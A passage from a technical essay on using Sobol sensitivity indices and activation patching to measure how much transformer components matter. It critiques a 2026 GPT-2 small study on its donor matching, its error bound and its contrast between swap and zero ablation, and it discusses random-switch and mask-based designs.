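| $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that patching has produced off-distribution activations. This check is useful because a true total index never exceeds 1, but it detects only some cases. For $X_1 + X_2$, the marginal redraw gives a plausible 0.26, five times the total index and about half the value under the product distribution.

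An experimenter can estimate a proper total index with random donors by comparing two patched runs, instead of comparing a patched run with the ordinary one. For each base prompt, the experimenter patches the component from two random donors in turn, then divides half the mean squared difference between the two patched margins by the variance of the patched margins. The component's activation is independent of the base prompt in both runs, so Jansen's proof applies exactly. For $X_1 - X_2$, with $X_2$ the same in both runs, this gives 0.5. However, none of the runs in the calculation is one the network would produce by itself.

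### Do the later layers recompute?

Unlike resampling one input of a flood model, which leaves the other inputs unchanged, patching a transformer component also changes the activations of later layers, because they read the residual stream that the component writes to.

In the same example, suppose that $X_1$ comes from an early component and that a later one computes $X_2 = 0.9X_1 + 0.44Z$, where $Z$ is independent information from elsewhere in the prompt. The correlation is still 0.9, and the output is

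$$Y = X_1 - X_2 = 0.1X_1 - 0.44Z.$$

If the experimenter patches $X_1$ and lets $X_2$ recompute, the output changes by only $0.1(X_1' - X_1)$, and the index is $0.01/0.2 = 0.05$. If the experimenter instead freezes $X_2$ at its original value, the index is 5, which is 100 times as large even though the component and the donors are the same.

The total effect of a patch is the change when later components are recomputed, and its direct effect is the change when they are all frozen at their outputs from the unpatched run. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect, which is not the same as the total index.

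The difference can be large in real networks. When Guo and colleagues swapped the output of an early component, holding the late attention modules and MLPs at their original outputs removed 82% of the mean squared change in the margin.

A Sobol index for one of the 24 components of GPT-2 small would hold the other 23 fixed, so it would describe a direct effect, which limits how informative it is. The final stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and the model turns it into logits with a normalisation and a linear map. If we ignore the normalisation and keep the two answer tokens the same, the margin is a weighted sum, $Y = \sum_i w \cdot X_i$ plus a term from the token vectors. The marginal-redraw score of component $i$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot X_i)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and there are no interactions. A head that multiplies the outputs of two earlier components creates an interaction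 between them, but this interaction shows up only if the head can recompute its output. If the head is frozen, the effect of that multiplication appears as dependence among the inputs.

Total effects can also fail to give a Sobol index. In the example, 0.05 is a true Sobol index because $X_1$ and $Z$ are independent and $Y$ is a function of the two. It is also the closed index of $X_1$, the share that Mara and Tarantola's method gives to an input that comes first. But in a network, the same prompt determines $X_1$ and everything else the later component reads, so $Z$ is usually correlated with $X_1$, and the mismatch that produced an index of 5 occurs again.

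*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for a network's input features by giving each feature credit only for what it adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. Their analogy is a relay runner who receives the baton late, hands it on later still, and is responsible only for the extra delay. They model each feature's added part as an independent noise term, which lets them relate the scores to Sobol indices. Components inside a network have no noise of their own, so this kind of score would be zero for all of them.

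### Replacing with a fixed value

Zero and mean ablation insert the same constant $c$ in every run. For independent inputs, the mean squared change then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(c, X_{-i}))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-i}] - f(c, X_{-i})\right)^2\right].$$

The first part, divided by the variance of $Y$, is the total index. The second depends on the constant $c$ and explains Sobol′'s result that the error is never below the total index. If $c is drawn at random from the component's distribution, the second part equals the first on average, which gives the factor of 2 in Jansen's formula.

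Halving is wrong for ablation because the constant that replaces the activation adds no variance of its own. Guo and colleagues halve both their patching and their zero-ablation scores to put them on one scale. This is fine for comparing the two interventions, but the halved ablation score could be anywhere from half the total index upwards, even with independent components. Using a constant also doesn't solve the problem of correlation. In the example $Y = X_1 - X_2$ with $X_2$ frozen, replacing $X_1$ with its mean gives an error of five times the output variance.

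A method's name doesn't always reveal which kind of replacement it uses. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) compared replacements in a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. One method used the dataset mean. Another, called "resample", averaged a component's activations over several altered inputs, so the replacement was a fixed value for each input, not a random draw. A third used the activation from a single altered input. When they patched every component in the encoder, the correct token "sin" stayed among the model's top three choices in 0% of cases with the dataset mean, 24% with the average over altered inputs, and 70% with a single altered input, in which a cosine replaced the sine.

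Averaging the margins after patching is different from averaging the activations before patching. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that averaging a model's predictions over $n$ conditional redraws increases the squared error by an amount that tends to $1 + 1/n$ times the total index (before dividing by the variance). With one redraw the factor is 2, as in Jansen's formula, and with many it approaches 1. Patching in an average activation does not guarantee this result, because a nonlinear network's output for an average activation is generally not its average output.

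### Should replacements respect correlations?

Researchers who explain predictions from input features have argued for years over whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. They usually call the scores from marginal replacement "interventional" and those from conditional replacement "conditional" or "observational".

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal replacement. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number entered into a program. Entering a different number is an intervention on the program, and it leaves the other entries unchanged, however the features are related in the world. The other features should therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution. Conditioning on the entered value would change that distribution to reflect the statistical dependence between the features.

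Janzing and colleagues also object that conditional Shapley values give credit to an input the function ignores, such as $X_2$ in the earlier example $Y = X_1$, while marginal ones do not. They conclude that SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values, correctly uses marginal averages, although its creators had justified these only as an approximation to conditional averages.

The objection about unused inputs applies to Shapley values and closed indices, but not to the total index, which is zero for unused inputs under either kind of replacement. However, if the other inputs exactly determine an input, the total index with conditional replacement is zero for that input even when the function uses it. Hahn and colleagues point out that the marginal version avoids this, because $\tau_i'$ is zero only when the function doesn't depend on input $i$.

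The objection to marginal replacement is that it evaluates a model on combinations of inputs absent from its training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with features for pregnancy and gender, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They also simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. When they measured importance by shuffling features in random forests and small neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above the three others with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was correct for a linear model, so the error came from how the flexible models extrapolated. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on similar data, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data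 than near it.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, connect this to Sobol indices. They prove that, for a model that predicts perfectly, shuffling a feature freely raises the mean squared error by $2\tau_i'$, while a conditional shuffle raises it by $2\tau_i$. One of their conditional methods transforms every feature to a normal distribution, predicts each feature from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors. If the dependence between features is Gaussian, the new points follow the original distribution exactly.

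Reyero Lobo and colleagues give a further reason to prefer conditional redraws. Redrawing can identify a feature that adds nothing if either the predictive model or the conditional sampler is accurate, whereas the usual alternative, retraining the model without the feature, needs two accurate models. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls the conditional estimator a strong candidate for scientific discovery because of this robustness. In a linear setting, its error also shrinks with the square of the training sample size, while the error from retraining shrinks only in proportion to the sample size. However, these results assume that no feature is a function of the others. If a component is an exact function of the others, there is no prediction error to shuffle, so the "redraw" returns the original activation and the score is zero.

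In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They tested this on two problems. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. In the second, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking, because it also counted informative genes that the fitted model had left out.

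The loan test favours marginal scores by design, since setting a feature to its average is an intervention on the model. But applicants also want to know about such interventions. The gene test concerns the biology, and the fitted model is only a means of studying it. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the system around it. The dispute is still open, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional scores for risk management.

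The argument for interventions is stronger for a neural network's components than for features, because the network is what is being studied and an experimenter can actually overwrite its activations. The network's response to an unusual combination of activations is a fact about the network, so extrapolation doesn't make the measurement wrong, but the measurement can be irrelevant if the score comes mostly from combinations that no ordinary prompt produces.

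"Interventional" also has two meanings. Janzing and colleagues can equate an intervention with marginal replacement because changing one input to a program doesn't change its other inputs. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), an intervention on one feature can also change the features it causes. The same happens inside a network when later components recompute after a patch, so an interventional score could measure either the patch's direct effect or its total effect.

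### Mean dimension

Researchers have also used Jansen's formula to measure how much a network relies on interactions. For independent inputs, the total indices add up to

$$\sum_i T_i = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} |u|\, S_u,$$

because the formula counts an interaction among three inputs three times. This sum is the mean dimension, the average number of inputs in a term of the Hoeffding decomposition, weighted by variance. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1. For $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$ it is 1.5.

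*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) estimated the mean dimension of a network that classifies handwritten digits, using thirteen ways of drawing the pixels independently. The values for the ten outputs (before the final conversion to probabilities) ranged from 1.35 to 1.92, which is very low for a function of hundreds of pixels. But images with independently drawn pixels don't look like digits, so these values describe the network's behaviour on images unlike those it was trained on.

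Hahn and colleagues followed the mean dimension through the layers by treating each neuron as an output. They first trained a small network on a standard test function with three independent inputs and a known mean dimension of 1.24, and their estimate for the network was 1.241. In the first layer, the neurons' mean dimension averaged about 1.01 before the nonlinearity and 1.19 after it, as expected if interactions come from the nonlinear steps. The type of nonlinearity also affected the mean dimension, which was 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with the smoother tanh in an untrained network with 200 random inputs.

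Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so for an image classifier they added a layer that turns uncorrelated coordinates (principal components) back into pixels, and varied those coordinates instead. Uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent, and the results suggest that this matters. In the ReLU version of the LeNet-5 classifier, one linear layer had an average mean dimension of 0.79. With independent inputs the value can't be below 1, so either dependence or estimation error must have affected it. For the toy functions at a correlation of 0.9, marginal redraws give a "mean dimension" of 10 for $X_1 - X_2$ and 0.53 for $X_1 + X_2$, although both functions are additive and would have a mean dimension of 1 if the inputs were independent.

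### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question about a component | Replacement | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the network respond when this activation varies? | Random donor | Later ones recompute |
| How much does it write directly into the answer? | Random donor | Frozen |
| What does it carry that the others don't? | Conditional draw | Frozen |
| What would deleting it do? | The constant that will take its place | Later ones recompute |

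When inputs are correlated, replacing an activation estimates the total index only if the replacement is drawn from its distribution conditional on the other components' activations. If those activations determine the replaced one exactly, the index is zero. The index is still worth estimating for a coarse summary of the activations, or with donor prompts that match the base prompt in chosen respects.

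For random donors, reporting the mean squared change in the margin, in squared logits, next to the variance of the margin would be clearer. Readers could then see that patching changes the output more than ordinary prompts do, without mistaking 5 for a share of variance. Someone who wants a share can use the design with two donors. For deletion, the error after ablation is the quantity of interest, and a Sobol index would at best give a lower bound on it.

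Jansen's identity holds exactly for variables in the prompt that the experimenter draws independently, such as the order of the two names in the John-and-Mary sentences. Redrawing the order and running the whole network again gives the total index of name order. The experimenter can then run the original sentence with only one head's activation taken from the altered sentence. The resulting squared change is on the same scale as the total index of name order, and it measures how much the margin moves when information about the order changes in that head alone. It isn't a Sobol index of the head, however, and such changes needn't add up across heads.

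## What have Sobol-style indices found inside transformers?

In the most direct test so far, a June 2026 study, Guo and colleagues scored every attention module and MLP in GPT-2 small with a version of Jansen's formula, a method they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. They found that the first MLP matters most when the model recalls a fact, although three standard scores rank it between 9th and 13th of the 24 components. The MLP does matter, but much of the disagreement between the scores has a simpler explanation than the one Guo and colleagues give, and the result depends little on the Sobol theory.

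### Two scores for each component

The study covers three tasks. The factual recall prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. One prompt is "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", where the answer is "Yahoo". Indirect object identification uses sentences of the John-and-Mary type. In induction, the model has to continue a synthetic sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. For each task, Guo and colleagues used 500 pairs, each with a base prompt and a donor, and changed activations only at the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

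They give every component a swap index and a zero index:

$$\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}} - \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}}.$$

Here $Y_{\text{swap}}$ is the margin after replacing the component's activation with the donor's, and $Y_{\text{zero}}$ is the margin after zero ablation. If $\delta$ is positive, the wrong content reduces the margin more than no content does, and they call the component a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, they call it a substrate, meaning that later layers need its output but depend less on what it contains.

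The donor is one of the ten prompts nearest to the base prompt on 13 standardised features. These are the margin and each of the twelve layers' direct contribution to it. The matching is meant to keep the donor's activation close to one that could occur with the base prompt.

### Results on the three tasks

In factual recall, the first MLP had a swap index of 0.181 and a zero index of 0.078, so the difference $\delta$ was 0.103. The attention module in the tenth layer had a swap index of 0.044. In one example, replacing the first MLP's output on the Yahoo prompt with its output on the donor prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

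Guo and colleagues tested what the first MLP and the tenth attention module carry by controlling what the donor had in common with the base prompt. They used subjects that appear in at least three kinds of fact, with 141 pairs for each condition. When both the subject and the relation (the kind of fact) differed, the first MLP scored 0.214. Keeping the relation the same lowered this to 0.081, while keeping the subject the same lowered it only to 0.172. The tenth attention module's score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same, but hardly changed when the relation stayed the same. They conclude that the early MLP carries the relation and the late attention module carries information about the subject. One head in the tenth layer scored 0.041, more than any other head in the last three layers, and they identify it with a head that earlier research had linked to fact retrieval.

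The MLP's effect is mostly indirect. It is the early component that lost 0.82 of its effect when Guo and colleagues froze the late layers. Of that loss, 0.57 required freezing the late MLPs, 0.17 required freezing the late attention modules, and freezing either group was enough for the remaining 0.08. This helps explain why direct logit attribution, which counts only what a component adds to the margin directly, ranked the MLP only 11th. With the late layers frozen, as a true Sobol index would require, the MLP's index would fall from 0.181 to about 0.03.

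The ranking depends on the task. On the John-and-Mary sentences, $\delta$ was highest for the attention modules in layers 10 and 11, at 0.446 and 0.237, and was −0.122 for the first MLP. Of the 56 components in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention module had the largest swap index in factual recall. Its $\delta$ was strongly negative, which makes it a substrate by Guo and colleagues' own criterion, although they see its large swap index as the same early-layer effect in a different module. Qwen's first MLP is better evidence that the effect carries over, because it had a positive $\delta$ and a swap index 5.37 times its zero index.

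### The relation or the last word?

The first MLP may carry the identity of the last word, which is simpler than the relation. At the last position, it receives the vectors for the last word and its position, plus whatever the first attention module has added from earlier words. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, treats this MLP as an extension of the model's word embedding. Deleting the original word vectors from the residual stream just after the MLP added its output lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers therefore seem to get the word's identity from the MLP.

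If so, swapping its output at the last position affects the later layers mostly as changing the prompt's last word would. In the Yahoo example, "by" would become "in". Prompts about the same relation often end in the same word, which would explain why donors with the same relation had less effect.

The other tasks also fit this account. The John-and-Mary sentences end in "to", so a swap changes little while deletion removes the word, and $\delta$ is negative. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task, had already found that knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the margin. In induction, the last word determines which earlier passage the model should continue, and in Guo and colleagues' example, swapping the first MLP's output dropped the right token to rank 3,408.

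Donors that end in the same word but concern a different relation would distinguish between the two explanations. The effect also varied widely across the 22 relations with enough prompts. The swap index was 0.93 for ownership (the relation in the Yahoo example) and 0.57 for occupation, but 0.10 or less for half of the relations.

### Signed and squared changes

Guo and colleagues attribute the MLP's low rank under zero ablation to the difference between replacing an activation and deleting it. But the two rankings also average changes in the margin differently. In the appendix on keeping only a few components, the zero-ablation ranking uses the average signed drop, while the swap ranking uses squared changes. If deleting a component raises the margin by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average drop is 0 but the mean squared change is 9.

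The first MLP again ranked first when the changes from mean ablation were squared, scoring 0.103 against 0.027 for the next component. According to the caption, it also ranks first under zero ablation, presumably with squared changes. So deletion seems to find the same component when the scoring is the same, and the 9th place probably has more to do with averaging than with deletion.

The study tried several replacements for the same two components:

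| Replacement | First MLP | Tenth attention module |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random donor, same task | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Donor from the John-and-Mary task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Dataset mean | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

(The last two rows come from a rerun in which matched donors gave 0.170 and 0.038.)

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation more aggressive than mean ablation. Guo and colleagues also call mean ablation gentler, but in their own data it damaged both components more than zero ablation did.

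The noise row deserves more attention than they give it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, examines how much of an intervention's effect any disturbance of the same size at the same place would produce. If the noise here was about as large as a typical swap, more than half of the first MLP's score would not depend on the donor's content. The donor contrasts partly avoid this problem because they compare one real activation with another, although donors from a different relation may also be further away.

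### Keeping only a few components

Guo and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping the highest-ranked components, setting all the others to zero at the last position, and checking whether the model still scored the right answer above the foil. The unmodified model did so on 91.2% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the average margin as a fraction of its original value.

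| Ranking | Keep 2 | Keep 4 | Keep 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap index | 70.0%, 0.785 | 75.4%, 0.502 | 81.6%, 0.764 |
| Zero ablation (signed) | 57.4%, 0.264 | 78.0%, 0.449 | 81.4%, 0.636 |
| Size of output | 64.2%, 0.376 | 64.2%, 0.360 | 81.4%, 0.636 |
| Random | 59.5%, 0.267 | 63.1%, 0.356 | 67.7%, 0.400 |

With two components, the swap ranking beat zero ablation by 12.6 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 18.6). However, zero ablation was a weak baseline at this size, because its pair did slightly worse than an average random pair. Zero ablation had the higher accuracy with four components, and the two rankings were about equal with eight. The pair chosen by the swap index kept more of the margin than the four components chosen the same way.

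Setting the removed components to zero probably inflates all of these numbers. In a similar test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the model kept 33% of its predictions when zeros replaced everything outside the chosen circuit, but only 3% when activations from other inputs were used instead. Zeroing also removes components that lower the answer's logit, so the logit can rise above its original value.

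Guo and colleagues zeroed the blocks only at the last position. All 24 components still processed the earlier words, and the kept attention modules could use the results. Pruning would remove the blocks at every position, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's claims that zeroing a block this way is equivalent to pruning it and that the eight-component version removes 54.3 million of the model's 124.5 million parameters.

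### Why a swap scores twice as high as a deletion

The first MLP's swap index is 2.31 times its zero index, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that incorrect content is much more disruptive than absence. But a ratio of about 2 is what the simplest possible component would produce. Suppose a component adds $W$ to the margin, where $W$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and nothing else in the network responds to the change. A random donor supplies an independent value $W'$, so

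$$\frac{\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}}}{\mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(W' - W)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]} = \frac{2v}{v + m^2}.$$

The ratio is 2 when $m = 0$ and no higher for any other mean. This is the factor of 2 in Jansen's formula, which applies to random draws but not to constants.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the same effect geometrically. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer and place every intervention on a scale of doses, where +1 is the original activation, 0 is the midpoint between the pair and −1 is the partner's activation. A full swap moves the activation twice as far as removing the signal does, so if the output is linear, its squared change is four times as large. A random donor has the same answer as the base prompt half the time, and in those cases the output doesn't change, so the average squared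 change is twice that of removing the signal. Results from four language models support the linear assumption. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions of downstream directions at the half doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

The reported ratio of 2.31 is hard to distinguish from 2. The ratio was about 2.2 on the rerun pairs. The 95% interval for the swap index alone, from 0.13 to 0.24, corresponds to ratios between 1.7 and 3.1.

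The study's Proposition 4 contains the same arithmetic. It splits an activation into varying content and a constant, plus small residual terms, and shows that $\delta$ is positive when the variance that the content causes in the margin exceeds the square of the constant's effect on it. "Channel" and "substrate" are therefore names for a variance and a squared mean. If the residual terms are negligible, the ratio can't exceed 2, so the interesting cases are the tenth attention module, with a ratio of about 4, and Qwen's first MLP, with 5.37. There, the donor's content may affect the margin more than the component's own content does, or the response may be strongly nonlinear. But ratios this high also mean that the residual terms are not small, and the interpretation of $\delta$ depends on their being small.

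The sign of $\delta$ also depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Swapping $X_1$ gives a mean squared change of 2 and deleting it gives 1, so $X_1$ is a channel. Moving a constant between the components gives $Y = (X_1 + 3) + (X_2 - 3)$. The output and the swap result stay the same, but deleting the first component now gives a mean squared change of 10, which makes it a substrate.

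Replacing and deleting measure different things, as the study says. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the effect of patching depends on the contrast between two prompts' activations, the effect of ablation depends on the activation itself, and neither effect limits the other. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) better isolates the damage from misleading content, which it calls "spoofing", by replacing the component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Any further loss from a random replacement is then due to spoofing, and the result doesn't depend on where zero lies.

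### Matching donors on the output

The donors are matched partly on $Y$, the quantity whose variance the index is supposed to divide among the inputs. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, with independent Gaussian inputs that account for 90% and 10% of the variance. With random donors, Jansen's formula gives total indices of 0.9 and 0.1. If the donors instead have exactly the same $Y$ as the base prompt, any difference in $X_1$ is offset by an opposite difference in $X_2$. Swapping either input then changes the output by the same amount, so both indices are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. If $Y$ depended on $X_1$ alone, a donor with the same $Y$ would have the same $X_1$, and the index for $X_1$ would be zero even though it is the only input that affects $Y$.

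The actual matching is much looser, since $Y$ is one of 13 features and the donor is any of ten neighbours. It seems to have had little effect. When Guo and colleagues widened the pool from the single nearest neighbour to the nearest 100 and then to all prompts, the first MLP's index moved between 0.124 and 0.189 with no trend. This is reassuring about bias, but it also gives no sign that matching brought the swaps closer to conditional draws, which was its purpose. A true conditional draw would give this MLP an index of zero, because the token vectors and the first attention module determine its output.

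Matched donors shared the base prompt's relation slightly more often than chance, and reweighting the pairs to correct for this gave 0.197. The first MLP also ranked first with each of three random seeds for the sampling and matching. According to the main text, the top three components were identical across seeds, but in the appendix, second and third place varied among three components. The seeds all use the same trained network, so they test the sampling but not whether another training run would produce the same early MLP.

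### The error bound

Guo and colleagues justify the name "Sobol" with Proposition 1, which compares the swap index with the total index that the component would have under the product distribution:

$$\left|\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}} - \mathrm{ST}^{\star}\right| \le \frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

$B$ is an upper bound on the absolute value of the margin, and $v_0$ is a lower bound on its variance under the product distribution. The first error, $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$, measures how far the real margins, with and without the swap, are from those of an ideal function of the components' activations. The second, $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$, measures how far the margin's variance and the mean squared change are from the values they would have if the components were independent.

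The proposition assumes that $4B\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}} \le v_0/2$. When the two sides are equal, the error bound is 1.5 if all the error comes from dependence and 2 if it all comes from the first term. The ideal index lies between 0 and 1, so the assumption allows an error bound larger than the index's whole range. In a simulation with two components, the actual error stayed below the bound in all 16 configurations that met the assumption, but such a loose bound is easy to satisfy.

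The study's clamping experiment suggests that GPT-2 small doesn't meet the assumption. In the simulation, the ideal function holds the other component fixed when one changes. In GPT-2 small, swapping the first MLP's output changes the margin by a root mean square of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.181} = 0.60$ standard deviations. With the late layers frozen, 18% of the squared change remains, so the root mean square change is 0.26. The swapped margins with and without freezing must therefore differ by at least about 0.35 standard deviations. This is a rough minimum for $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ because only the late layers were frozen.

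The assumption allows at most 0.25. It implies that $v_0$ is at most twice the margin's variance, and $B$ must be at least the standard deviation. The real limit must be stricter, since $B$ has to cover the largest margin in the data.

### An index above one

Guo and colleagues treated an estimate above 1 as a warning sign of off-distribution activations. For this reason, they excluded 3 of the 72 combinations of task and component in GPT-2 small from interpretation: the first attention module in the John-and-Mary task and in induction, and the first MLP in induction.

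But an index can exceed 1 without any unusual activations. Let $Y = X_1 - 0.5X_2$, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and their correlation is 0.6. Each of the four combinations of values occurs at least 10% of the time in ordinary data, so swapping $X_1$ never produces a new one. The variance of $Y$ is $1 + 0.25 - 0.6 = 0.65$, and the mean squared change in $Y$ from swapping in a random donor's $X_1$ is 2. The index is therefore $2/(2 \times 0.65) = 1.54$.

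The example meets every assumption of Proposition 1. There is no interchange error, the variance under the product distribution is 1.25, and the dependence error is $1.25 - 0.65 = 0.6$, just under the limit of 0.625. The ideal index is 0.8. An estimate can therefore exceed 1 even when the assumptions hold. Here it does so only because of the correlation, as with the two nearly cancelling components in the previous section. A zero index can also exceed 1 just because the component's average output is large.

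The flag can also miss unusual activations. Gaussian noise, which the first MLP would not normally produce, scored 0.101. The flagged induction result may be valid if swapping the MLP's output changes which word the later layers treat as the last. Comparing the patched activations directly with those from ordinary prompts would better test whether they are off-distribution.

### What the findings owe to Sobol indices

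None of the rankings depends on the Sobol theory, because every component's score has the same denominator, $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and ranking by the undivided mean squared change would give the same order. The donor contrasts, the clamping result and the sign of $\delta$ don't depend on the theory either. The study doesn't estimate closed indices or interactions between components, or check whether the scores behave as shares of variance.

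Squared changes can reveal components whose signed effects cancel out, and choosing donors by what they share with the base prompt can narrow down what information a component carries. The evidence is strongest for the tenth attention module, whose score fell by almost 80% when the donor had the same subject as the base prompt.

No one appears to have published a replication or a reply by early December 2026. In October, two of the three researchers returned to a related problem in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which studies sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a model's activations as combinations of thousands of latent features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often select features by how their activity varies with the model's output, then delete or strengthen them. One selection method the paper examines is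 an importance score designed for dependent variables.

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", deleting the feature that this score ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. This example was chosen after the analysis to illustrate the problem, but the wider results are consistent with it. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted the direction of a deletion's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear fit to the observed activations.

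Guo, Li and Chen also prove that no score based only on observed activations and outputs can, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which activations normally vary. Two networks can produce the same outputs along those directions but respond differently when activations are pushed in another direction. The proof applies to closed Sobol indices and Shapley effects computed from ordinary prompts, and handling correlations better would not remove this limitation.

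*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses Hoeffding's decomposition in a setting where it works as intended, with prompts containing three variables whose values the experimenter controls. The study decomposes the last token's activation at each layer over all combinations of these values, then examines the geometry of the interaction terms and their causal role at different depths. As in the image-classifier experiments of Kharyuk and colleagues, the method describes what a layer represents but does not assign the layer a share of the answer's variance.

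## Can components be made independent by switching them off at random?

An experimenter can control a network's components as well as the words in its prompts. Suppose each component has a switch, set by a separate random draw, that either leaves the component on or ablates it. The switches are independent even though the activations remain correlated, so the Hoeffding decomposition holds exactly for the output as a function of the switches.

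Let $Z_i$ be 1 if component $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $q$ be the probability that it is on. Let $F(Z)$ be the margin on a fixed prompt when the network runs with those settings and later components recompute. This setup does not require the activations to have a density or to be free of exact relations between them.

The exact copy, $X_2 = X_1$, shows the advantage of using switches, because we can use them to find which of the two the output depends on directly. If it depends directly on $X_1$, zero ablation gives $F = Z_1x_1$, where $x_1$ is the activation on this prompt, and the second switch has an index of zero. If it depends directly on $X_2$, which the network computes from $X_1$, then $F = Z_1Z_2x_1$, and both switches matter equally because turning off either one makes $F$ zero.

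### A different variance

The drawback of random switching is that the indices divide up the variance of the ablation experiment, not of the network's normal behaviour. Suppose one component adds 3 to the margin on every prompt, and a second adds 1 on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the others. In ordinary runs, all of the variance comes from the second component. With random switches, the margin on any one prompt is $3Z_1 \pm Z_2$, and the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

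Averaging the margin over prompts before decomposing it would reduce the second component's index to zero, because its contributions cancel. Scoring each prompt separately avoids this.

The result also depends on what "off" means, because zero and mean ablation define different functions $F$. The decomposition is exact for either function, but it describes a network with many components switched off at once, often with off-distribution activations.

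### Masks over image regions and concepts

In 2021, Fel and colleagues applied this design to the regions of an image, using continuous mask values instead of on/off switches. Each region gets an independent value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the region unchanged, 0 replaces it with a baseline such as black, and values in between mix the two. The masks come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the range of possible values more evenly than random draws do. Jansen's formula then gives each region's total index. Its assumptions hold here because redrawing one mask value leaves the others unchanged. Fel and colleagues reported explanations as good as or better than those of comparable methods, with about half as many runs of the network.

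*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) moves the masks inside the network. It approximates one layer's activations on many image crops as weighted sums of a few non-negative directions, called concepts. For a new image, it multiplies each concept's coefficient by an independent mask value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the remaining layers. Each concept's score is the total Sobol index of its mask. In one example, a classifier labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants.

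The ranking was tested on more than 100,000 images by removing or adding concepts in order of importance. The class score changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the ranking from TCAV, an earlier method based on the derivative of the output in a concept's direction. This is good evidence that the masks find concepts the classifier uses, though the Sobol ranking was compared with only one other method. On average, the masks leave each concept at half its normal strength, so the indices describe how the classifier responds to weakened concepts. The indices also cover a single layer, so the question of how to compare a concept with the earlier ones that produced it does not arise.

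### What a regression on random ablations estimates

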